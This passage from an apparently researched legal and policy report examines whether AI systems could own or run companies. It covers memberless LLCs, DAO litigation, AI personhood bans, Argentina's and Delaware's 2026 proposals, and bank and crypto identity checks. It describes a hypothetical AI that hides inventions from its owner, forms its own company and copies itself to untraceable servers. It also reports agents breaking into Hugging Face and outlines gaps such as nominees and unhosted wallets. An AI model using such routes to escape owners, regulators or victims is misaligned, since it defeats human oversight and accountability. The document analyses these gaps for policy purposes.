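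Fagan reads the uniform act much as Bayern does, arguing that if its drafters had wanted to forbid memberless companies, they could have put the 90-day rule on the list of rules that nobody can change. But he calls the legal status of such companies after 90 days uncertain.

Dissolution wouldn't end Fernhill immediately anyway. A dissolved LLC goes through winding up, during which it sells its property, pays its debts and can still go to court. Winding up can take years, and Bayern thinks software could direct it too.

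### Would a court allow it?

Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, relies partly on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on his reading a company with no persons in it stops being an LLC. The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers who run the company. Scherer also argues more broadly that legislators never meant to let software own things, and that judges would reject the result as absurd even if the statutes' wording allowed it.

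Bayern answers that a definition can't override the rules that govern dissolution. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute lets some LLCs continue for a time without members. Other states let people form "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until somebody needs them. Single-owner companies once seemed just as odd, and courts came to accept them.

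This is a good answer to the claim that an LLC can never be without members, but it is less convincing for a company meant to have none for decades. Bayern accepts that a shelf LLC, which is meant to get an owner later, differs from Fernhill, which Ruth has designed never to have one.

He also doubts that the question would reach a judge in a form that favoured Scherer. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. They haven't lost anything, so it is hard to see what they could sue for. The seller has been paid and can hardly expect to get the house back and keep the money. In the same eight months, an online business might have completed millions of transactions that nobody wants to undo.

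But a creditor, even one with nothing against robots, would have a much better reason to sue than a neighbour. If one of Fernhill's vans injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian's lawyer might ask the court to declare Fernhill dissolved so that somebody had to sell the vans and pay him. If the vans weren't worth enough, the lawyer might argue that Ruth had never really left.

No court appears to have decided whether a zero-member LLC run by software can last. Bayern needs only one state's courts to agree with him, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Fernhill could register there and deliver parcels elsewhere. Only the first such company would need a human founder, since one LLC can form another. A state could still dissolve Fernhill for breaking the law, and Bayern accepts that legislators could rule out such companies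 by changing their LLC statutes.

### Members who can't interfere

If a court insisted that every LLC must have a member, Ruth could form a second LLC, Ashdown, make it and Fernhill members of each other, and then leave both. Each company would still have a member, but no human would be a member of either. Delaware's corporation law makes this harder for corporations by denying votes to shares that a corporation holds in itself through a company it controls. LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

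Bayern's other method keeps human members but makes them powerless. For example, an LLC could have 1,000 members, each paid a small fee to join, and an operating agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or any change to the agreement. The founder also pays 20 members to promise always to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the software stays in charge even if all the other members want to remove it.

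Four friends could do the same more cheaply by requiring unanimous consent and promising one another not to interfere. They could still all change their minds, but that might be unlikely if they set up the company because they believed in it. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC at a member's request, although Bayern notes that courts rarely do.

An LLC controlled by an AI system would be hard to spot because its operating agreement is private and its founder could name a false member. A law requiring every LLC to have a human member might therefore produce many companies whose human members have no control. To prevent this, legislators would need a rule about who can make decisions, which is much harder to check than a name on a form.

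### Corporations and companies abroad

Bayern's method wouldn't work directly on Larkfield, because Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, and Fagan finds that the same rule applies across American states. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many states follow, shareholders can agree unanimously to do without a board, but they then keep control themselves. An LLC doesn't need a board, and another company can manage it.

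This difference matters less if one kind of company owns the other. Fernhill could buy all of Larkfield's shares, leaving Larkfield without a human owner. Larkfield would still need a human director, who could refuse an order or report a crime, but Fernhill would have the votes to replace her with someone more compliant.

European law is less flexible. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) compares three countries' rules. In the United Kingdom, every company must have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership needs only two members, and both can be companies. If both left at once, no rule would end the partnership automatically. It probably wouldn't last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and nobody could sign its accounts. The registrar might eventually strike it off for failing to file them.

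A German limited company can lose its only member, for example if it inherits its own shares. Most German scholars thought that it could then exist only until it was dissolved. One of their objections was that a company without members has no way to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues think this objection is weaker if software can make those decisions. Germany also requires human directors.

A Swiss foundation never has members, which might suit an AI system. However, it needs a board of human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. The trustees might let an AI system do all the work, although Swiss courts might then hold them liable for its decisions as if they had made them.

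### The people behind a DAO

Judges have already dealt with ventures that were supposed to run on software, such as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO that hasn't registered as a company is still subject to the law of business organisations. In most American states, people who carry on a business together for profit are partners even if they never meant to be, and each can be personally liable for all the business's debts.

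The founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading platform, handed control of it to a DAO in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, alleged that they hoped this would shield it from enforcement. The regulator sued the organisation, by then called Ooki DAO, and delivered the court papers through a help chat box and an online forum. A federal judge in California accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. In June 2023, because the DAO had never appeared in court, he entered a default judgment ordering it to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

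In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, customers who lost money when a hacker robbed the bZx platform sued people and firms connected with it. A federal judge in California ruled in March 2023 that they had made a plausible case that the holders of its governance tokens, which carried votes, were partners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, in November 2024, another judge allowed similar claims against three investment firms that had allegedly helped govern the DAO, but dismissed the claim against a fourth because the complaint didn't show enough involvement. Both judges ruled at an early stage, when courts assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

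In these cases the judges looked past the software to the people who voted or stood to profit. They would have more trouble with Fernhill, a registered company with no token holders. They could still ask whether Ruth had really left. If she could rewrite the software, or if Fernhill paid her a large monthly "consulting fee", a court might treat her as the company's owner.

If she kept nothing, she would have given away a business. Few people would do that with a courier firm, but some might do it for a cause. Bayern and colleagues imagine a wealthy founder who wants to preserve an archive forever and trusts software more than future trustees. An AI system might also persuade a founder to give her firm away.

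The absence of people could also affect a company's constitutional rights. Hoel and Aguirre worry that AI systems will use companies to fund election campaigns. Bayern and colleagues set out three ways a court could rule on a company's rights when no people are involved. It could give Fernhill the same rights as any other company. It could decide that companies have constitutional rights only because people act through them, in which case Fernhill would have none. Or it could protect Fernhill's property but not its political spending. Under either of the last two, Fernhill could keep trading but would find it harder to influence elections.

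### What the personhood bans cover

Several states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's, from 2022, is the oldest. According to *Prohibition of AI Personhood*, artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". North Dakota followed in 2023 by excluding AI from its legal definition of a person. SAN reports in *States rush to deny AI personhood* that Utah's 2024 law, like Idaho's, stops government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person.

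*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve states with bills since 2022 and four, including Tennessee, where they have passed. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

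The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He was mainly concerned about companies shifting blame to AI. In an interview reported in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he gave the example of a self-driving car company that blames a crash on its software. A personhood ban is a reasonable response to that concern and has much the same purpose as California's AB 316.

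As Markovic points out, the ban on AI personhood does little about an ordinary company run by software, such as Larkfield. Fernhill is a harder case. Bayern would say that the LLC is the legal person and the software is only a procedure named in its operating agreement. An opponent in Idaho could reply that the ban applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", and that recognising a company made up only of software amounts to granting the software personhood.

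Idaho's law also has an exception for any corporation or other business entity that the state recognised before July 2022. This could mean types of entity, in which case it protects every LLC, including Fernhill, or individual companies, in which case Fernhill is too new to qualify. The first reading seems more natural, since the second would deny Idaho's newer companies a protection that legislators presumably meant them to have.

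Ohio's bill would go further. Representative Thad Claggett introduced it in 2025 to declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood, Pluribus News reports in *States want to clarify*. The bill would also deny them the legal rights of a spouse, a manager or a property owner, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

The part about managers is the most relevant to Larkfield, because it concerns who runs a company and not just who owns it. But an Ohio firm could appoint a human manager who approved whatever the system recommended. A company formed in another state might also argue that its own state's law decides who may manage it. And a ban on AI property owners wouldn't clearly affect Fernhill, since its vans are registered to an LLC.

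### Where liability breaks off

In Bayern's companies the founder leaves on purpose, whereas Fagan considers an AI system that leaves by itself. In his hypothetical case, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a program, Orphan AI, to look for inventions that could connect existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Orphan AI finds several such inventions, doesn't report them, and sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., which uses them to sell medical diagnostic software.

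As long as Orphan AI is doing its assigned work, Parent is responsible for the consequences. It makes little difference whether a court calls the program a tool or an agent. Fagan thinks that under present law the program would probably fail when it tried to set up its company, because a corporation needs human directors and an LLC without members might last only 90 days.

He then supposes that the law did allow Orphan, Inc. to exist. Parent never asked for this company, doesn't control it and may not have been able to foresee it. If the diagnostic software missed a patient's tumour, Parent's best defence in California would be that the harm was unforeseeable, which AB 316 still permits. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives a reason this defence might fail. AI agents have exceeded their instructions often and publicly enough that a company using one should expect this, even if it can't predict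 exactly what the agent will do. Fagan himself suggests strict liability, under which Parent would pay whether or not it had been careless.

He would also let Parent claim Orphan, Inc. and its profits, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Parent would then have a reason to keep investing in such programs, and the patient could sue a company that has money.

None of this works if nobody can connect Orphan AI to Parent. The program might have copied itself to a rented server without any record of where it came from, or Parent might have removed the record to avoid tax and lawsuits. A patient might then be able to sue Orphan, Inc., but not anyone behind it. Fagan argues that making the AI system a legal person wouldn't solve this, because the system could create untraceable programs and have them secretly pass their earnings back to it.

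Today's technical standards for AI agents don't close this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds that they can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they could be traced to OpenAI, and California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If the same agents had been running on anonymous servers paid for in cryptocurrency, the state might not have known whom to sue.

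## Argentina's and Delaware's proposals for AI-run companies

Bayern's method relies on gaps in LLC law that legislators probably didn't intend. In 2026, Argentina and Delaware proposed letting software run companies openly. Argentina's bill would rewrite the country's company law, while Delaware's draft would set up a supervised trial.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would replace a 1972 law. It would also digitise company paperwork, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026).

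The bill introduces "automated companies", which may use AI to carry out tasks and make management decisions. According to Stanciuc, such a company could sign contracts and hold assets with AI agents or robots in charge, and wouldn't need human shareholders. The contracts and assets would belong to the company, because the bill doesn't make the AI system itself a legal person, although EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI. But if a company had no shareholders and an AI system made its decisions, it would still be an AI-owned firm in the sense used here.

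The bill also creates a company form for DAOs, which relies more on people. Members hold digital tokens instead of shares, and the software must let only holders who have passed an identity check trade them. The managing body must consist of humans, whose appointments go on a public register. A human legal representative must act for the company whenever the law requires a person's signature. If Ruth moved Larkfield to Buenos Aires and turned it into a DAO, its software could set prices and pay for fuel, but the representative might have to sign for a new depot. The representative could refuse, although a nominee like Colin probably wouldn't.

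The promoter is the person who signs the founding document and gets the company started. Stanciuc reports that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. This liability ends once the company is properly registered and takes over those obligations. Suppose Ruth, the promoter, orders forty vans in March, and the company completes its registration and takes over the order in May. Until then, the seller can pursue her personally for the price. If one of the vans hits a pedestrian in June, the pedestrian can't sue her just because she was the promoter.

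The pedestrian could still collect damages from the company, which must pay for harm its software causes. He could also sue an administrator who had acted maliciously, abused their powers or broken the law. The promoter's liability therefore does little to replace the threat of prison that Hoel and Aguirre think machine corporations would escape.

Two other rules make a DAO easier to monitor. Its digital accounts must be publicly verifiable and complete enough for someone to reconstruct its finances later. It must also dissolve if a change to its software removes or undermines the identity checks on its members.

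### The dispute in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The government argues more broadly that company law should be more flexible and suit businesses built on AI and blockchains. Milei has presented the plan as a way for companies to do without people, though Stanciuc notes that the bill depends on people more than he suggests.

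The safety of a company run by software depends not only on how often it has accidents, but also on whether someone can stop it and whether its victims can collect compensation. Such companies might well have no more accidents than companies run by people, but that wouldn't guarantee the other two conditions. Muñoz reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Experts interviewed by EFE called the plan a leap into the void that could make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". That criticism applies better to an automated company with no shareholders than to a DAO with human administrators.

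The bill stalled, but the committee took it up again on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). Nine days later, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had agreed to change it. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, promised much firmer liability for automated companies, with "responsables físicos", human beings who would answer for them.

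El Día reports that the new wording would require a responsible person, who could be either a human or a legal entity. Bullrich said the managing body would need at least one legal entity competent to control the automated systems. A company could therefore fill the role instead of a human, and an AI-run company might look especially well qualified. If the same wording replaced the rule that a DAO's administrators must be human, the amendment would make the bill less strict.

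*Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and it has rules for identifying a company's real owners. The government's proposal was still a bill as of the latest reports, from late September 2026.

### Delaware's company with one owner

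Delaware's draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dates from 2 June and would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC could sue, be sued and do whatever its stated purpose required, except banking. Its name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase, so that people dealing with it would know what it was.

Each AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The general rules allow the member to be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But during the trial, only an "entity" formed in Delaware could take part, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. If Larkfield became an AIC during the trial, Ruth would have to own it through another company, such as Larkfield Holdings.

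The member must appoint an AI agent as manager. The agent runs the business and keeps a signed record of every action. If the company loses its AI manager, the member runs it and has 30 days to appoint another. If the member doesn't, a court may dissolve the company. Ana could therefore take over Larkfield in an emergency, but she couldn't choose to run it permanently.

The member keeps considerable power over the AI system. The member can alter the system's abilities or training, read all the company's records, change the company's stated purpose and dissolve it at any time. The member can also take out profits, as long as enough capital remains. The AI manager may decide to pay out profits too.

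Unusually, the member owes the company duties of loyalty and care. Larkfield Holdings would probably breach those duties if it took Larkfield's best customers for itself. But only the member may sue in the company's name, so Larkfield Holdings would have to sue itself. A later owner or a court-appointed receiver might bring the claim, but the AI manager couldn't.

The draft blocks Bayern's method of leaving a company without members. An AIC with no member dissolves, and its operating agreement can't override that rule. If Larkfield Holdings ceased to exist, somebody would have to sell the vans, pay the creditors and close the business.

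However, no rule requires a human at the end of the ownership chain. If Delaware's courts accepted zero-member LLCs like Fernhill, one could qualify as an AIC's member. The draft forbids one AIC to be the member of another but doesn't mention ownership through another company, so Larkfield could own an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. The committee in charge of the trial could reject such an application. Applicants must name a human contact, but Colin could do that job without owning or controlling anything.

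### What a victim could collect

Delaware's Secretary of State would set a minimum capital requirement for AICs. An AIC would have to hold at least that much in cash or safe short-term securities, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that amount. As long as it met these and the other capital tests, a victim couldn't make the member pay merely by showing that the company was the member's instrument or agent.

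The member would still be liable if it used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. It would also be liable if it let the company do business that it should have known was outside the stated purpose. This would give owners a reason to read the reports. If Larkfield's system started speculating in shares, Ruth's holding company couldn't escape liability by saying nobody there had read them.

The capital rules might go further than the drafters intended. Suppose Larkfield has assets of $1 million, the minimum capital is $100,000, and a pedestrian wins a judgment for $3 million. Larkfield would then need more than $3.1 million in assets to be adequately capitalised. The draft requires the member to add capital whenever necessary and lets creditors enforce this duty, so a literal reading would let the pedestrian make Larkfield Holdings put in more than $2.1 million.

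Another section says the member is not liable for the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", merely because it is the member. A court would have to reconcile the two sections. Even if the pedestrian won, Larkfield Holdings might have no money, and Ruth would have an owner's usual protection. Applicants must prove they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but the draft sets no continuing capital requirement for them. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

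The draft also makes it easier to prove what an AI-run company knew and intended, which was one of Hoel and Aguirre's worries. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it has stored or can work out from its training, and that it intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. A prosecutor might no longer have to search a billion documents for a motive. But there would still be nobody to imprison unless a person had taken part.

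### A trial lasting up to two years

AICs could exist only in Delaware's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules. Each application would need approval from a committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The committee could exempt a participant from particular laws or licences, but the agency responsible for a rule could veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply, and people could still claim damages.

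An AIC could test its business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities. Since entities exclude individuals, Larkfield could sign a delivery contract with a shop but not with a customer at home. This would shield consumers from bad contracts. The first AICs would also do business only with other organisations, somewhat like the companies in Critch's Production Web.

Each counterparty would get a warning that the trial is temporary and that Delaware doesn't endorse the product. The pedestrian in front of the van isn't a counterparty, so he wouldn't get one. The committee would have to consider the risks to him in advance, because an applicant must describe the risks to people outside its contracts.

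Each trial could last up to 24 months, but the member could dissolve the company sooner. The Secretary of State could also dissolve it immediately on reasonable grounds, including harm to Delaware's residents. The company could appeal to the committee, but the draft rules out judicial review of the committee's decision under the state's administrative law. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve a company that broke the law or lacked capital.

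Since dissolving a company doesn't delete its software, applicants must swear that they can shut down the AI agent, and must describe their emergency measures. The draft doesn't require them to demonstrate a shutdown. In a small trial, a shutdown would probably be easy because few people would depend on any one AIC. Shutting one down wouldn't show that a government could shut down AI-run companies that supplied a country's food and electricity.

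The public would learn little during the trial. A public certificate would name the AIC's member and purpose, but it couldn't include further information, such as who owned the member. Records that participants gave the state would be exempt from public-records requests, although regulators could share them with other agencies, including foreign ones. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, raises concerns about how this exemption affects transparency and accountability.

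The committee could publish interim reports but wouldn't have to. Its final report would be due within six months of the last trial's end, but the act would expire 36 months after enactment. If the last trial ended in the act's final month, the report's deadline would fall after the act had expired.

### Who wrote Delaware's plan

The plan began with a 2025 resolution that asked Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Commission to draft legislation for the sandbox. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was working on the rules with ideas from a group formed by Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. A committee proposed the draft in June 2026, according to Spotlight Delaware.

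In July, Patibanda-Sanchez promoted the plan with John Nay, the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai. Their Fortune commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), argues that a legal form makes an AI system "legible to law" because people can trace what it did and claim damages from a definite target. It adds that the modern corporation was also controversial when it was new.

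The pedestrian can already sue Larkfield, an ordinary corporation. An AIC would give him somewhat more, including a named owner, minimum capital and a record of the AI manager's actions, but only if the owner chooses to form one. Nay himself co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' existing laws clearly stops an AI system from running a company.

Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, sees a conflict of interest in a plan written jointly by the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. The draft makes this concern more serious by having that official, the Secretary of State, administer the sandbox, chair its committee, appoint two other members and set the minimum capital. She would have a large part in judging whether her own idea had worked, mostly from confidential records. The Attorney General and the Governor's four appointees would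 provide some check on her.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents. According to Quinn, Delaware's proposal was still a draft on 19 November, not yet introduced in the General Assembly. Because it includes a tax and fees, it would need a three-fifths majority in each house.

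### The two proposals compared

| | Argentina's bill | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | Human shareholders are optional in an automated company; a DAO has token holders who have passed identity checks | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial |
| Who decides? | AI may make management decisions, but a DAO needs human administrators | An AI manager, whose training the member can change |
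| Who pays? | The company, the promoter until registration, and administrators for their own misconduct | The company, the member in some cases, and perhaps the member whenever capital runs short |
| Who can stop it? | A DAO's human administrators can refuse to act, and some changes to its software dissolve it | The member, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery |
| Can a company stand where a human should? | Apparently yes, under the amendment announced in August | Yes as owner, though the official contact must be human |

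Delaware's draft gives outsiders much clearer ways to stop a company, while Argentina's DAO form makes the accounts easier for the public to check. Under both proposals, though, a company can fill a role meant to keep people in control. A clause requiring a human at the end of each ownership chain would bring either proposal closer to the real human control that Hoel and Aguirre demand, but that human could still be a nominee.

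### Competing for registrations

Even a strict law may achieve little if companies can register somewhere else. For this reason, LoPucki expects states that compete for charters to end up with no meaningful regulation. Many legal scholars view this competition more favorably. Roberta Romano, for example, called it the "genius" of American corporate law because states that want registrations have to pay attention to what investors need.

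Romano's argument works best for disputes between a company and its shareholders, who chose to invest and can sell their shares. LoPucki replies that company law also determines who may control a company and what governments can find out about it. Those rules affect people who never agreed to anything, such as the pedestrian. If a state let companies hide who runs them, it could please every investor and the pedestrian would still have nobody to sue.

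Delaware has the motive that LoPucki describes. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, and Delaware News quotes state senator Stephanie Hansen as saying the sandbox would put Delaware "ahead of other states". Each AIC would pay the state $1,000 a year, so 100,000 of them would bring in $100 million. But the committee would have to approve every application, so anything like Hoel and Aguirre's thousands of sister companies is unlikely during the trial.

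The draft's conditions are stricter than those for an ordinary LLC, which needs no AI-specific approval and might even survive without members, so they don't look like a race to abolish rules. A founder who disliked them could form an ordinary LLC and let software run it, so Delaware would be competing with its own looser company law. In Argentina, criticism in the Senate led the government to promise tighter rules, though its wording may not deliver them. Neither proposal was in force at last report, so neither place has yet had to decide whether to loosen its rules to win registrations back from a rival.

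Under its Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act of 2022, the Marshall Islands already lets a DAO register as an LLC, which gives the venture a legal identity and its members limited liability. This makes the country a plausible base for Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations, but recognising a DAO isn't the same as allowing a company with no people in it, because a DAO may have thousands of human token holders who vote on what its software does. Quinn notes that several American states also recognise companies governed through blockchain software.

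Delaware's requirement that an AIC's member be a local entity would do little to keep out foreign owners. A Marshall Islands company could form a Delaware LLC and use that as the member, if the committee approved. The draft also lets the committee make agreements with foreign regulators, under which Delaware could recognise companies authorised elsewhere as participants. If Argentina passed its bill and signed such an agreement, an Argentine automated company might be able to own a Delaware AIC. The ban on one AIC owning another wouldn't apply, because it covers only companies formed under Delaware's new law.

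Countries can refuse to accept another country's company law, but only within limits. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark couldn't refuse to register a branch of a British company just because its Danish owners had formed it in Britain to avoid Denmark's capital rules. That protection depended on European Union law, so a company from the Marshall Islands wouldn't have it. In *Trabrennbahn* (2008), Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a German partnership, a form that exposes the people behind it to personal liability.

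A court could apply the German approach to a machine corporation, but it would first have to decide where the company was really run. For Larkfield, that might be the office where Ana works. But an AI system that rents servers in six countries might have no obvious headquarters. And if its company had no members, there would be no partners to hold liable.

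## Bank accounts, identity checks, digital wallets and paid stand-ins

Even if the law lets Fernhill Vans exist with no members, the company still needs money to buy diesel and somewhere to keep it. American banks have to find out who is behind a company before they serve it, so bank rules might stop an AI-owned firm that company law permits. However, while these rules require a human manager, they don't always require a human owner, and they let the bank rely on most of what the customer tells it.

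### What a bank has to establish

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to get a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account. An individual must also give a date of birth. A company gives a place of business and usually a taxpayer number, and can use its founding documents to prove that it exists. Fernhill could probably supply all of this, since it has a depot and Ruth could have obtained the tax number before she left.

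A second rule covers the company's beneficial owners. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, explains that these include every individual who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, directly or through other companies. They also include one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. At Larkfield, Ruth and Ana both meet the ownership threshold, and Ana can also count as the person who runs the company.

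A company may have nobody in the first group. If 100 people each own 1 per cent, the bank doesn't have to record any of them as owners. Fernhill has no owners, so it could leave that part of the form blank too. But every company must name someone who runs it, and FinCEN expects this to be a senior official with access to information about daily operations. The rule doesn't mention AI, but software has no date of birth or passport, so a company with no human officers would fail the check.

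The bank might let such a company open an account while the bank checks its identity. It must have procedures for customers it can't identify, covering when to refuse an account, how the customer may use one during the checks, when to close it, and when to report suspicious activity. Fernhill might have an account for a few weeks and then lose it.

Ruth could avoid the problem by opening the account while she was still Fernhill's member and manager, and resigning afterwards. Banks don't have to ask again at regular intervals. They must update their records when they learn something that suggests the owners may have changed, but Ruth's departure wouldn't visibly change Fernhill's business. Since February 2026, banks have also been allowed to skip the check when an existing company customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt what it told them before. Compliance Alliance's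 *Grand Opening, Grand Closing* quotes FinCEN as expecting more changes, so the rules may loosen further.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has a similar fallback in Recommendation 10 of its standards. Banks should look for the people who own a controlling share, then for anyone who controls the company in another way. If they find nobody, they record a senior manager. This makes sense for a company with thousands of small shareholders, but it also lets a company satisfy the standard without a human owner.

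### The end of ownership reports for American companies

Until recently, Fernhill would also have had to tell the government who owned or controlled it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

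FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. The change means that a bank may be the first institution to ask who is in charge of an ownerless company, and perhaps nobody will ask if the company never opens a bank account.

Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report any foreign individuals who own or control them. Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations in the Marshall Islands would therefore have a reporting duty that Fernhill doesn't. But they wouldn't have to report an American, so Colin could be more useful to them as a stand-in than someone from Majuro.

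### Money that needs only a key

A bank knows who holds each account, but anyone who has the secret key to a digital currency wallet can spend what is in it. If Fernhill's software has the key, it can pay a supplier without showing that it, or anyone else, owns the money. A court might later decide that the money belonged to Fernhill or to Ruth, but the supplier would already have been paid.

FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) calls a wallet "unhosted" when the user alone controls the keys. FATF's standards put most duties on intermediaries, such as exchanges that swap digital currency for dollars. When money moves from one unhosted wallet to another, no intermediary has to check either party or report anything suspicious. Anyone can see the payment on a public blockchain, but only as a transfer between two strings of characters.

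With an unhosted wallet, the orphaned AI system that Leibo and colleagues imagine could keep paying for its servers after its owner died, even if it had no legal right to own the money. The owner's heirs might have a claim to the money but lack the key needed to spend it.

The same gap affects financial services that run on software. FATF expects countries to regulate anyone with enough influence over such a service, and notes that many supposedly decentralised services have people in control. If nobody can identify such a person, there may be no operator to regulate.

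### Where someone can still say no

Bitcoin's price moves too much for a courier company that has to pay regular wages, so the company would probably prefer a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Stablecoins in circulation were worth $316 billion in October 2025. But most have a central issuer, which can often block a wallet or freeze the coins in it. An AI system that held such coins could therefore lose the use of them within minutes, even if nobody else knew the key to its wallet.

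FATF wants more issuers to have this power. According to JD Supra's summary, *FATF Targeted Report On Stablecoins And Unhosted Wallets*, it also recommends "allowlisting" where appropriate, which lets a coin move only between wallets approved in advance. This would restrict an unidentified AI system much more than freezing would, because the system would need approval before receiving its first coin. It would also make stablecoins much less convenient for everyone else.

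Issuers can't always freeze coins. DAI, a large stablecoin, has no freeze function, and FATF reports that freezes of another coin, Tether, in mid-2025 may push sanctioned Iranian users towards DAI. People can also lock up a coin on one blockchain and issue a "wrapped" copy on another, where the original issuer may not be able to freeze the copy.

Cryptocurrency exchanges are another place to stop the money, because most businesses eventually need ordinary currency. Licensed exchanges must identify their customers, but informal brokers often don't. North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025 and moved it through more than 125,000 wallets. They often convert stolen funds into Tether and then into cash through brokers. If a heavily sanctioned state can find people to cash out its stolen funds, an AI system with money to spend probably could find such people too.

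An AI system might not need to convert its stablecoins into ordinary money. North Korean organisations have used Tether, a stablecoin, in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in ammunition. FATF has little data on how often people buy ordinary goods with stablecoins, and wants governments to monitor whether they become common enough that users rarely need to convert them. The companies in Critch's Production Web no longer need to convert, except in the version where some banks automate to keep up with them. An exchange can't block a mine's sale of ore to a factory if both are willing to keep the coins.

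An AI system also needs suppliers, and some of them will want identification as well as payment. The owner of the computers it runs on can ask for a name or switch them off. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. This would have helped against a company in the Marshall Islands, but much less against Fernhill, which is American.

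If Larkfield rents a depot for $20,000 a month, the landlord may ask Ruth to guarantee the rent personally, which means she pays if the company can't. Nobody can do that for Fernhill. The landlord might accept a year's rent in advance instead, but Fernhill would then have to pay $240,000 up front, a sum Larkfield could spend on vans. Insurers and lenders might set similar conditions. Having no owner would slow Fernhill down at first, but would matter less once it could afford to pay in advance or buy the depot.

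These people and companies don't answer to any one authority. Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for settings where AI agents deal through public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. In such a setting, an issuer, a cloud company and a landlord might each stop part of a business while the rest of it carried on.

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes the same rule for chains of control made up of shell companies or software. If a chain doesn't end with a natural person or another accountable party, the proposed identity system treats the company or program at the bottom as "origin-less" and keeps it dormant. Under this rule, Fernhill couldn't use any service that required such an identity, but it could still deal with anyone who didn't ask for one.

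### Payment systems for AI agents

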